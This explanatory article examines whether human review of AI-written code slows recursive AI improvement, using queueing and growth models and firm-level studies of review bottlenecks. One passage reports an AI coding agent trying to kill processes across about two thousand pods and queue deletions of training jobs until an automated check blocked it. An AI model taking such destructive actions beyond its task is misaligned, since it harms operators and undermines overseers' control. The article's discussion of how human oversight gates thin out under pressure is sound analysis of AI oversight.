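# Human Review of AI-Written Code: Whether It Slows Recursive Improvement and How Many Errors It Catches

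## What is a review gate, and where do people approve AI-written code?

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change to software before it joins the project's shared code. Code review is the norm in industry and in open-source projects, and many organisations enforce it with a review gate, a rule that a change or action may not proceed until a designated reviewer has approved it. For decades people wrote the changes as well as reviewing them, but now the author is often a coding agent, an AI system that writes, runs and edits code over many steps with little human input. Agents write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories, including code that helps build the next generation of models, and people still approve part of it.

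### The life of a change

Suppose a customer reports that an application's export button does nothing. An engineer passes the report to a coding agent, which reads the surrounding code, edits a few files, runs the program and tries again until the button works. The agent then opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the shared codebase so that it can be checked before anyone accepts it. The pull request shows the "diff", a line-by-line comparison of the old code with the new.

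Next, automated tests, builds and code scanners run on every proposed change without a person. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, even this step can wait for a human. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that when its own agent, Copilot, submits a change, the automated workflows do not start until someone clicks a button, because those workflows may have access to passwords and other secrets. In March 2026, GitHub added a setting to skip this approval, which is still required by default. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for a person delays the test results.

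A reviewer then reads the diff. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) describes this process at Google. The reviewer comments on particular lines, the author revises the code or replies, and they repeat this until the reviewer marks the change "LGTM" ("looks good to me"). Over 80% of changes needed at most one round. After approval, someone merges the change into the shared codebase, and the company eventually releases it to users.

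The strictness of a review gate depends on settings that outsiders rarely see. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, administrators can require a set number of approvals and passing automated checks before anyone merges, and can cancel an approval if the code changes afterwards. By default, though, administrators can bypass these rules. When Copilot wrote the change, the approval of the person who asked for it does not count towards the required number, so someone else has to review it. Previously that reviewer had to be a person, but GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) introduced an option, off by default, that lets an AI reviewer's approval count in the parts of the codebase administrators choose.

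If the new export button turns out to corrupt files, the engineers can revert the change, which undoes the merge. Researchers often count reverts as a sign of faulty code, but the measure is rough because many faults never lead to a revert, and because a revert restores only the code. It can't undo a data leak or remove a pipeline bug's effects from a model that has already been trained.

### Actions, changes and research steps

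The pull request is one of three places where a person can say no to an AI system. Evidence about one does not automatically apply to the others.

The smallest unit of approval is a single action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user for permission before running a command or modifying a file. This kind of approval can prevent harm while the agent is still working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand "pods" (units of running software) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check blocked the commands. Reviewing pull requests would not have prevented this damage, because it would have come from running commands rather than merging code.

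Approving actions one at a time produces so many prompts that people keep clicking and stop paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue". Users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of Claude's plans, so they are far more selective about larger, less frequent decisions. Most of the approved actions were presumably harmless. To test harmful ones, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been careless because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic sells the product. Those caveats don't as easily explain why refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. In August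 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its individual and team plans.

When people approve a code change, they review a larger unit of work, the finished diff with its test results. They can keep a fault out of the shared codebase and away from users, but they cannot undo what the agent did while producing the change. This gate also doesn't cover code that nobody intends to merge, which is common in research. The statistics in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* separate scripts and experimental code from the code that staff merge into production. An experiment can therefore run on code that no second person has read, and its result can still influence what the laboratory does next.

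At a still larger gate, people approve a research step, deciding whether to start an expensive training run, which line of work gets the processors, or whether a result is good enough to build on. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with staff from leading AI companies, lists setting priorities among ideas and allocating computing power among the typical tasks of a research scientist, as distinct from an engineer. In an older interview quoted in *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes*, Sholto Douglas, then working on Google's Gemini models, called the split of computing power between training runs a strategic decision that every such team has to make. A refusal at this gate can end a whole line of research after perhaps an hour's meeting, but the people in that meeting won't notice a coding error such as a misplaced minus sign.

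### What review is for

Code review began as a meeting. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM set out a formal process of planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up, in which the author and reviewers sat in one room and went through the code line by line. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, puts the effort at up to three per cent of a project's total. Gathering everyone in a room was itself a burden, and the large open-source projects of the following decades mostly used a looser process in which contributors sent their changes to a mailing list or issue tracker and other members replied when they could. Companies built tools for the same exchange, and GitHub's pull request made it available to everyone else. At Google, in data from 2014 to 2016, the median change altered 24 lines and had one reviewer, and the median review took under four hours.

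Code review was originally meant to find defects, and programmers still give that reason first. In 2013 Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, of whom 44% ranked finding defects as their main reason for reviewing. They also sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, mostly small logic errors, while 29% concerned tidiness and readability. The 14% figure is not a catch rate, the share of real defects that a reviewer finds, because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. Bacchelli and Bird's interviews suggest why so few comments concerned defects. Reviewers need to understand a change to find deep faults in it, which is the hardest part of reviewing, but they can comment on formatting without that understanding.

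Review is also meant to spread knowledge of the code. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand. Catching bugs was a welcome but secondary benefit, and review also meant that more than one person would know each part of the system.

The knowledge that review spreads helps reviewers find faults later. In the Microsoft survey, 82% of programmers said that reviewers who already know the files give different feedback, which they mostly described as deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. When a colleague wrote the code, at least one person understood it before the review began, and reviewers at Microsoft often went to ask that colleague about it in person. When an agent wrote it, the reviewer may be the first person to understand it, or may approve it without understanding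 it.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Monperrus argues that agents can serve every goal of review more cheaply than people, and can explain a change on demand better than a busy colleague would. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which the law requires a named person to be accountable. He grants that teams would lose informal conversation and would need something like mentoring to replace it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) raises more concerns, citing a finding that 27% of pull requests in open-source projects contain some teaching and warning that reviewers who receive a ready-made risk report may skip the code itself. Monperrus shows that explanations would be available, but he doesn't establish that people would read them.

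*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of research as understanding the process and exercising informed control over it. A laboratory whose staff approve every change but understand few of them meets at most one of these two conditions.

### The loop

In recursive improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then speed up the next round. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help, and said in June 2026 that it had not reached that point. The looser process, in which people still take part, is already under way. In its simplest form, it runs from idea to code, experiment, result, and next model, then back to idea.

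| Step | What happens | What people can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A researcher or a model proposes a way to improve training | Which ideas deserve computing power |
| Code | An agent writes the code to try it | Whether a command may run; whether the change may merge |
| Experiment | The code trains a small model or tests a method | Whether to start the run, and when to stop it |
| Result | A researcher or an agent analyses the outcome | Whether to believe it, and what to try next |
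| Next model | The laboratory puts the methods that worked into a large training run | Whether to start the run; whether staff may use the new model |

A laboratory does not have to keep a person at every approval point. In April 2026 Anthropic reported a project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Agents proposed the hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared the findings among themselves, without needing a person to approve each experiment. They closed 97% of the gap that the project set out to close, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

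### Cycle time and throughput

"Review slows things down" can mean that review lengthens cycle time, the time from starting a change to merging it, or that it reduces throughput, the number of changes completed in a given period.

Suppose a team has one reviewer who can handle ten changes a day. Agents submit ten a day, and each change waits about a day for its turn, so throughput is ten changes a day and cycle time is roughly one day. If the agents speed up and submit fifteen a day, the reviewer still approves ten. Throughput stays the same, and the queue grows by five changes a day. After ten working days, fifty more changes are waiting, and the cycle time for a new change has risen to about six days.

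The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose by 51% over a year, while the share that received a review within 24 hours fell.

Which measure matters more depends on whether the pieces of work are independent. If they are, a long wait matters little, because the agents can work on something else. But if ten changes each build on the result of the one before, they will take ten days at a cycle time of one day, however many other changes the team merges in the meantime. Research laboratories run many experiments side by side, but the next good idea often depends on the last result. Review time also matters more when the author is fast. The median developer in Google's records wrote about three changes a week, so a four-hour review was a minor delay. For an agent that finishes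 in an hour, the same four hours are most of the cycle time.

### Two questions about one gate

We need to measure both how far human approval slows software delivery and AI research and how reliably it catches errors. Both depend on how much time reviewers have. A reviewer with five hours a day can give ten changes half an hour each. If thirty arrive, the reviewer can either leave twenty waiting or give each one ten minutes. The second option clears the queue, so the company's records show a short cycle time, but they don't show that each change was read less carefully. Monperrus expects mandatory human review to decay into a formality under time pressure, and Toner and colleagues expect automation and competition between laboratories to leave less time for human review. Chan and colleagues note that it is unclear how often errors introduced by AI get past human reviewers.

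A better checker can make a review gate both faster and more reliable, as the automated check on Claude Code's commands seems to have done. But if the reviewer and their hours stay the same, speeding up the gate usually means the reviewer reads less of each change.

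## How much can human review slow a process that speeds itself up?

Suppose a change takes ten days from start to merge, six for writing the code and four for review. An agent that writes ten times faster cuts the six days to 0.6, so the change now takes 4.6 days. Writing has become ten times faster, but delivery only 2.2 times faster. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines with many processors, which help little if part of a program has to run in sequence. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up of the whole process, S, as

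S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

where p is the share of the original time that goes into the step that gets faster, and s is how many times faster that step becomes. In the example p is 0.6 and s is 10, so S is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. An agent that wrote code instantly would bring p/s to zero and S to 2.5. No improvement in writing can beat that while review takes four days.

Amdahl's law assumes that review time stays the same, which may overstate the gain from the agent, because reviewers might need longer for code that nobody on the team wrote. If review takes 50% longer, the cycle lasts 6.6 days and the gain falls to 1.5-fold. If review takes 9.4 days, the gain disappears. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law when it reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck in its own work.

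### Waiting for a reviewer

Only part of a four-day review is reading. The rest is waiting for someone to be free, and the wait depends on how busy the reviewers already are. In the simplest queueing model, one reviewer takes changes in order, the changes arrive at random moments, and some take much longer to read than others. The average time from submission to approval is then

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

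with capacity and arrivals both in changes per day. Take a reviewer who can handle ten changes a day. At eight arrivals a day, a change takes half a day on average. At 9.5 it takes two days, although the reviewer still has a little spare time, because a quiet morning can't be saved up for a busy afternoon. Above ten, the backlog grows without limit.

A team could easily misread this curve as it adds agents. Going from five changes a day to eight adds less than a third of a day to each review, which few people would notice, but going from eight to 9.5 adds a day and a half.

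Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, offers a rule of thumb in *Every layer of review makes you 10x slower* (2026). The slowdown is in elapsed time, nearly all of it spent waiting. A bug fix that takes 30 minutes to write takes five hours once a colleague has to review it. It takes about a week if a team of architects must first approve a design, and a fiscal quarter if another team has to fit the work into its schedule. An agent that writes the fix in three minutes saves 27 minutes but does not shorten the five-hour wait for review.

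Pennarun knows of no theoretical basis for the factor of ten, but the queueing formula provides part of one. If the fix takes 30 minutes to review and the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the average review takes five hours including the wait, which is ten times as long. If the reviewer is busy only half the time, it takes one hour. The factor therefore depends on workload, and a company can lower it by hiring more reviewers.

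Pennarun also uses the rule to argue against the usual story of a technological singularity, in which recursive improvement keeps speeding up and the time needed for each further gain shrinks towards zero. Pennarun has never believed this story, because most of the time needed to get anything done is waiting time, and "you can't overcome latency with brute force".

### A loop with people in it

We can test that conclusion with a small model. Suppose each generation of AI takes a/s + h days to produce. The AI's share of the work would take a days at its starting speed, s is its current speed as a multiple of that starting speed, and h is the human time, which stays the same however fast the AI becomes. Suppose also that a is 100 and s doubles with every generation.

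Without human time, the generations take 100 days, 50, 25 and so on, and the total never reaches 200 days, however many generations there are. This is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the term, which is that capabilities go to infinity in finite time. The next case adds ten days of human time to each generation.

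| Generation | AI's speed | Days of AI work | Finished on day, if h = 0 | Finished on day, if h = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 150 | 170 |
| 3 | 4 | 25 | 175 | 205 |
| 5 | 16 | 6.3 | 194 | 244 |
| 10 | 512 | 0.2 | just under 200 | 300 |
| 20 | 524,288 | under 0.001 | just under 200 | 400 |

By day 200, the loop without people has completed every possible generation, while the loop with people is still on its third. Each generation with people takes at least ten days, so that loop can never complete more than about 36 a year. Pennarun is therefore right that waiting rules out a literal singularity.

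But growth can still be very fast, because the floor limits only how often a new generation can appear, not how much better each one is. By day 300 the laboratory has finished ten generations, and its AI is about a thousand times faster than at the start. From then on the speed doubles roughly every ten days. Human time has turned an explosion into exponential growth, but at that rate it would still feel like an explosion to anyone living through it. Even if each generation had to wait a quarter for approval, the AI would eventually double its speed four times a year, a 16-fold annual gain.

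People also take up a growing share of the time. Their ten days are 9% of the total in the first generation and 98% in the tenth. A laboratory that found its approvals took up a small share of the time today would learn little about their share a few generations later.

Burtsev (2026) reaches the same limit with a fuller model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He defines a reproduction number, R, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If R is above one, a small improvement in AI leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below one, the effect dies away. The improvement can't amplify faster than ln(R)/τ, however much research a laboratory does, where τ is the delay before the improvement feeds back into research. With R at 2 and τ at ten days, that is about 7% a day, or one doubling every ten days, as in the table. R doesn't depend on τ, so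 a longer delay slows the amplification but doesn't affect whether it happens.

Review can still determine whether improvements amplify or fade by reducing how much of the AI's help survives the development process. In Burtsev's model, R depends on three things: how much a better AI helps research, what fraction of that help survives, and how quickly further progress gets harder. He lists human review among the bottlenecks that can reduce the surviving fraction as the volume of work rises. Suppose the help would outweigh the growing difficulty by a factor of 1.5 if all of it survived. If 80% survives, R is 1.2 and improvements amplify, but if only 60% survives, R is 0.9 and they fade. Review that eventually passes every good change only delays the loop. But if reviewers have time for only some of the good changes and the rest are never merged, review can stop improvements from amplifying.

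Nobody has measured these quantities, as Burtsev acknowledges, and his simulations only illustrate what different values would imply. The main simulations all include a half-year delay. In the fastest one, AI still goes from broad human-level competence to far beyond it in under six months, compared with 72 years in the version without feedback.

The small model also depends heavily on its assumption that the AI's speed doubles with each generation. If speed rose by the same amount each time instead (1, 2, 3, 4), the generations would take 100 days, 50, 33, 25 and so on. The sum of these times has no limit, so there would be no explosion even without human involvement, though speed would still grow exponentially, doubling about every 70 days. With ten days of human time in each generation, growth would eventually become linear, with speed rising by 1 about every ten days.

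### Ways around the floor

A laboratory held up by human review would look for ways to reduce the delay, most obviously by hiring more reviewers. Adding a second reviewer to share a queue of 9.5 changes a day cuts the average time a change spends in review from two days to about an eighth of a day. Hiring more reviewers after that barely helps, because reading a change still takes a tenth of a day. Hiring also has to keep up with the agents' output. If that output doubles with each generation, a laboratory that started with one reviewer would need about a thousand after ten generations.

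Adding people also can't do much to speed up a decision that depends on one person understanding something. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes this argument about AI researchers. In its model, insights come in sequence, so running more agents doesn't help, but an AI that thought 100 times faster could fit a year of insight into a few days. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is less strict, and allows for diminishing returns to parallel work without ruling out such work. If *The Novelty Bottleneck* is even roughly right, the gap between people and AI widens at human review, because a laboratory can add reviewers but can't make them think faster.

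Another way to reduce the delay is to approve larger steps. Say the AI is already a thousand times faster than at the start, and the laboratory asks for approval after five doublings' worth of work instead of one. The AI needs half a day and the people need ten days, as before, but each approval now covers a 32-fold gain instead of a twofold one. This works only if people can judge the larger step in the same ten days, and Pennarun expects that they can't. In Pennarun's example, an agent finishes a week-long project in two hours, but the reviewer finds it too big to read, so the engineer has to cut it into pieces that each wait five hours for review. Someone then notices that there is no design document and calls a meeting, and the project takes a week again.

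Much research needs no approval. The minimum time between generations depends on how many approvals must happen one after another, not on the total number. If an agent runs 40 experiments in sequence and waits half a day for permission each time, review adds 20 days. If the same agent needs approval only for the final result, review adds half a day. Letting the AI work during review also helps, but less. If work on each generation fully overlapped with review, the first ten generations would take about 248 days instead of 300, and each would still take at least ten days.

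The floor disappears only if h keeps shrinking. If human time fell in step with the AI's speed, from ten days to five to 2.5, all the generations together would fit into 220 days and the explosion would return. Training each new model from scratch, another slow step, may shrink in a similar way. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that a laboratory can use a twofold gain in training efficiency to finish in half the time instead of to train a better model. On its central assumptions, doubling the pace of progress would take five doublings of software efficiency if training were instant, and six when training time is included. Acceleration then takes only about 20% longer. If training runs still last 100 days when AI takes over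 the research, the slowdown is about threefold, because the laboratory hasn't had time to shorten them.

More efficient algorithms don't make people read faster. AI can take over parts of the reviewer's job, such as running tests and explaining the change, but a person will still need some time to understand the result and decide. To cut review time below that minimum, a laboratory must either have people read less or remove them from review.

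Pennarun would like to remove the layers of review, which seems at odds with his argument against the singularity. He thinks a reviewer's job is to make each kind of review comment unnecessary. Programmers stopped arguing about spacing once a tool began to format code automatically. He insists that companies can't simply stop reviewing. They added layers of approval because mistakes become more expensive as a company grows, until the average new feature costs more in bugs than it brings in. But if engineers can build quality into the system and retire the reviews, an organisation can remove the waiting that he treats as unbeatable.

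### Weak links

The economics paper *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) suggests a more general form of Amdahl's argument, that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". It builds on William Baumol's observation in the 1960s that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones come to dominate it. In the same way, the ten human days rose from 9% to 98% of the time each generation took.

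Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, turn the idea into numbers. Their model treats production as a set of tasks that are all necessary, or "weak links". The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is below one, even an infinite amount of one task leaves total output finite. If the tasks that account for a share c of costs become infinitely productive, output rises by a factor of

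(1 / (1 − c))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With σ at one half, this reduces to 1/(1 − c), which is Amdahl's limit for an infinitely fast step. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2%. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, which makes the gain smaller. At that value, if machines became infinitely good at 95% of all tasks and never became able to do the rest, output would rise less than fourfold, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining 5%. Growth explodes only when machines take over the last tasks that hold output back. Even if machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, that would not happen until about 2060.

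The model implies that automating a laboratory's coding, experiments and analysis brings a limited gain for as long as people must approve the results. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) describes a similar division of labour, in which computers invert matrices very quickly but people still decide which matrix to invert.

Critics mostly accept the mechanism but dispute its strength and timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the disagreement largely to how seriously economists take these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, expects automation to come sooner and so predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. The numbers are also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their paper preliminary, and they measured past automation by asking ChatGPT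 which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they describe as "heroic".

A better reply, at least for code review, is that a task can be a weak link either because machines can't do it or because people don't let them. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may stay human for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and calming a patient with dementia at night, which machines can't yet do. Software can already approve a pull request, so approval stays a human task only while someone requires it to. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, however good the existing machines became. Most of the gain came from giving machines new tasks, and review is the next one in a laboratory where AI already does everything else.

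### Compute and other limits

Human review only matters as a limit if nothing else binds first, and the main rival is computing power. Researchers find out what works by running experiments, which need chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether this would stop a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on the same hardware. It uses a standard production formula:

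Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking that goes into research, α sets the weight of each input, and ρ measures how well computing power and thinking can replace each other. If ρ is negative and K stays fixed, the pace of progress has a ceiling even with unlimited thinking. With equal weights, the ceiling is twice today's pace at a ρ of −1, about six times at −0.4, 32 times at −0.2 and 1,024 times at −0.1, and there is no ceiling at zero. Economists' estimates for other industries run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would keep any explosion modest.

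Forethought expects a value between −0.2 and 0 for AI research. Estimates from manufacturing come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, but the argument extends them over many orders of magnitude. They also cover additional workers but not smarter or faster ones. Better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so laboratories can run more experiments on the same number of chips. Laboratories can also reorganise their research around whatever they have in abundance. Despite the limits on computing power, Forethought puts the chance of a software explosion equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year at 10–40%.

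The strongest objection is that new algorithms may help less without new chips. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones, about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. If improvements only help at ever larger scale, even a brilliant automated researcher with a fixed set of chips will eventually find ideas that the laboratory can't use. Cunningham and colleagues add that the pattern may exist because laboratories have been growing and so looked for ideas that work at larger scale.

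The formula can also be used with human approvals in place of computing power. If every change needs an approval, no amount of extra thinking can replace a missing one, and the number of merged changes can't grow until the number of approvals does. This limit is tighter than any of the estimates for computing power, but it is also easier to lift, because a manager can change an approval rule in an afternoon while a chip factory takes years to build. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that physical steps like building a factory will dampen self-improvement however capable the software is.

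How much human review slows a generation depends on the minimum length of the other steps. If a generation needs 0.2 days of AI work and ten days of human time, the human time is nearly all of the total. If it also needs a 90-day training run that nobody can shorten, removing every human approval would save about a tenth of the time.

All of this assumes that the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and estimate that each additional point would have to make research at least 15% more productive to meet the condition. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8.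 Over roughly that period, Anthropic's staff came to believe that AI had multiplied their output by four. That works out to about 9% per point, below the 15% required, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high.

By this estimate, the loop was not yet sustaining itself. Below the threshold, human review has no explosion to prevent, and ten days of approvals delay a laboratory by only ten days. But 9% is an average over a period when the benefit rose from near zero, so the latest models may provide considerably more benefit per point. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish research that AI could do alone from research that it does alone, because regulation or slow adoption can keep people involved after they are no longer needed.

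## Does review slow delivery in companies where AI writes the code?

If coding gets faster and review does not, changes should wait longer for approval, and the output of finished software should grow more slowly than the amount of code. Records from hundreds of companies now show both effects, but the review itself has changed in different ways. On average across 655 firms, it became slower and apparently more thorough. At one company that ordered its engineers to double their output, people commented on a shrinking share of the changes, and AI reviewers took over much of the checking.

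### More code than finished software

The broadest evidence comes from Jellyfish, which sells a tool for tracking the work of engineering teams. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used Jellyfish's records to follow software from the first lines of code to the finished task. According to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), the paper's November 2026 revision covers 445 million events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026.

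Because the firms adopted coding agents at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare the change at a firm that had just adopted them with the change over the same months at firms that hadn't. They did this to avoid crediting the agents with growth that would have happened anyway. If pull requests rose by 40% at the first firm and 10% at the others, only the 30-point difference would count as an effect of the agents. This method, called a staggered difference-in-differences design, gives the right answer only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, whose length has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. That is plausible, though a firm that wants to ship software faster might also speed up its legal approval.

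After a firm adopted agents, its engineers wrote 44% more lines of code and opened 35.7% more pull requests. They finished only 13.7% more tasks, an increase on the edge of statistical significance. Chen and Stratton count a task as finished when a team marks it as resolved in Jira, a task tracker, which happens once the code is running in the product. By this measure, a bit more than a third of the increase in pull requests reached the product. Earlier tools, which suggest code while a person types, had almost no effect on finished tasks.

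These estimates are still changing. The August version of the paper, with data up to March 2026, put the rise in pull requests at 23% and found no significant rise in finished tasks. It ruled out a rise in finished tasks above 12%, but the newer estimate is 13.7%. Recent agents may be helping teams finish more tasks, or the change of sample may have shifted a noisy estimate. In August, Chen and Stratton also checked whether teams had taken on bigger tasks, which a count would miss. They trained a model to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and the average prediction did not change after adoption.

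Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a wider gap between writing code and releasing it among more than 100,000 individual developers on GitHub. In the version of 27 May 2026, autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, the saved steps from which programmers build a change, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, reports corresponding increases at later stages of 50% for projects and 30% for releases, the packaged versions that developers publish for others to use.

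Press reports often give a different pair of numbers, 741% more lines of code and 20% more releases. IT Brew explains that these describe only "synchronous" agents, which edit code while the developer works alongside. The same agents increased the number of pull requests by 65%. Unless the average pull request became about five times as large, most of the drop from 741% to 20% happened before review, between writing the code and opening pull requests. Review and later steps can account only for the drop from 65% to 20%.

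Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy. In the weak-link formula, a value of 0.25 means that if AI became infinitely productive at tasks making up half of all costs, output would rise by just 26%. But the human effort includes deciding what to build and when to publish it, as well as reviewing code. Releases are also a rough measure of output, because a project that puts twice as many changes into each monthly release delivers more without releasing more often. In four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no rise in total usage, which could happen even without review because people have limited time for apps.

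### Where the changes wait

Chen and Stratton provide more evidence about review because they observe the stages between writing and delivery. After firms adopted agents, the time from submitting a pull request to approval rose by 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer to start and the review itself each grew by nearly 60%. Because 35.7% more changes also arrive and each takes longer to approve, a firm has about twice as many changes under review at any moment as before.

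A longer queue can't explain all of this, because in the simple queueing model changes wait longer for a busier reviewer, who still reads each one at the same speed. Larger changes don't explain it either, since lines of code rose only slightly faster than pull requests, making the average change about 6% longer. Reviewers seem to have found the code harder to approve. Comments per change rose by 38.6%, and in the August version a larger share of changes needed revision. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI adds to the reviewer's work by letting engineers write more code, and can add further to it by lowering the quality of the code submitted for review.

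Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The August version found no significant change in employment, so firms seem to have moved existing engineers into reviewing. Review labour rose by almost the same percentage as lines of code, which rose by 44%, but approvals still slowed down.

Adding reviewers may help less than the queueing model suggests, because in the model any reviewer can review any change. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that a firm's review capacity depends on how many of its people understand each part of the system, a number the firm can't quickly raise by spending more.

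AI review tools hadn't removed the delay either, although 79.1% of the firms had adopted them. People still did most of the reviewing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a similar result from 2,590 survey responses at one large software company. Developers there who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't. Developers with the worst backlogs may be the most likely to try these tools, so this result is only weak evidence that they don't help.

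Companies that sell tools to engineering teams report the same pattern, usually with bigger numbers. Faros AI compared teams within its customers' records in 2025. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests and took 91% longer to review them, but their companies showed no measurable improvement in how often or how quickly they delivered software. Houck reports that DX, another vendor, found that the median pull request grew by 64%. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivery (Kerner, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 2026). These figures add little to Chen and Stratton's, because teams that use AI heavily differ from other teams in many ways and the vendors have a financial interest in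 reporting the problem.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal: use AI to help double the number of pull requests each engineer merged per month within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers at the company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company, which makes customer-support software, put no limit on spending on AI tools, so the paper treats its gains as an upper bound for the industry.

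The order reached everyone on the same day, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use did not change. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started, and the gain reached roughly 1.5-fold at the level of use the company had built up by April 2026. Over the same period, pull requests per active developer doubled, from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The rest of the increase came to everyone at once in early 2026, so He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it AI caused. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

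The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, even though a target like this gives people a reason to split their work into smaller ones. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the gain.

Each active developer opened about twice as many pull requests, and more developers were active, so the company's total volume grew 3.1-fold. The number of people reviewing grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without writing anything stayed at about half.

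Because the total tripled, these shares hide how the absolute numbers changed. The number of changes with a human comment rose by about two thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, as before the order, but gave about twice as many silent approvals. The number of changes that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Each reviewer's capacity to comment seemed fixed, and the company kept up by letting most of the extra changes through without a human comment.

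The company's cycle times show the same thing. He and colleagues tracked the time that the slowest tenth of merged changes exceeded. For changes with a human comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the increase in volume to a peak of 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell. Delivery therefore appeared to recover in the combined figure, even though changes with a human comment still took longer than before.

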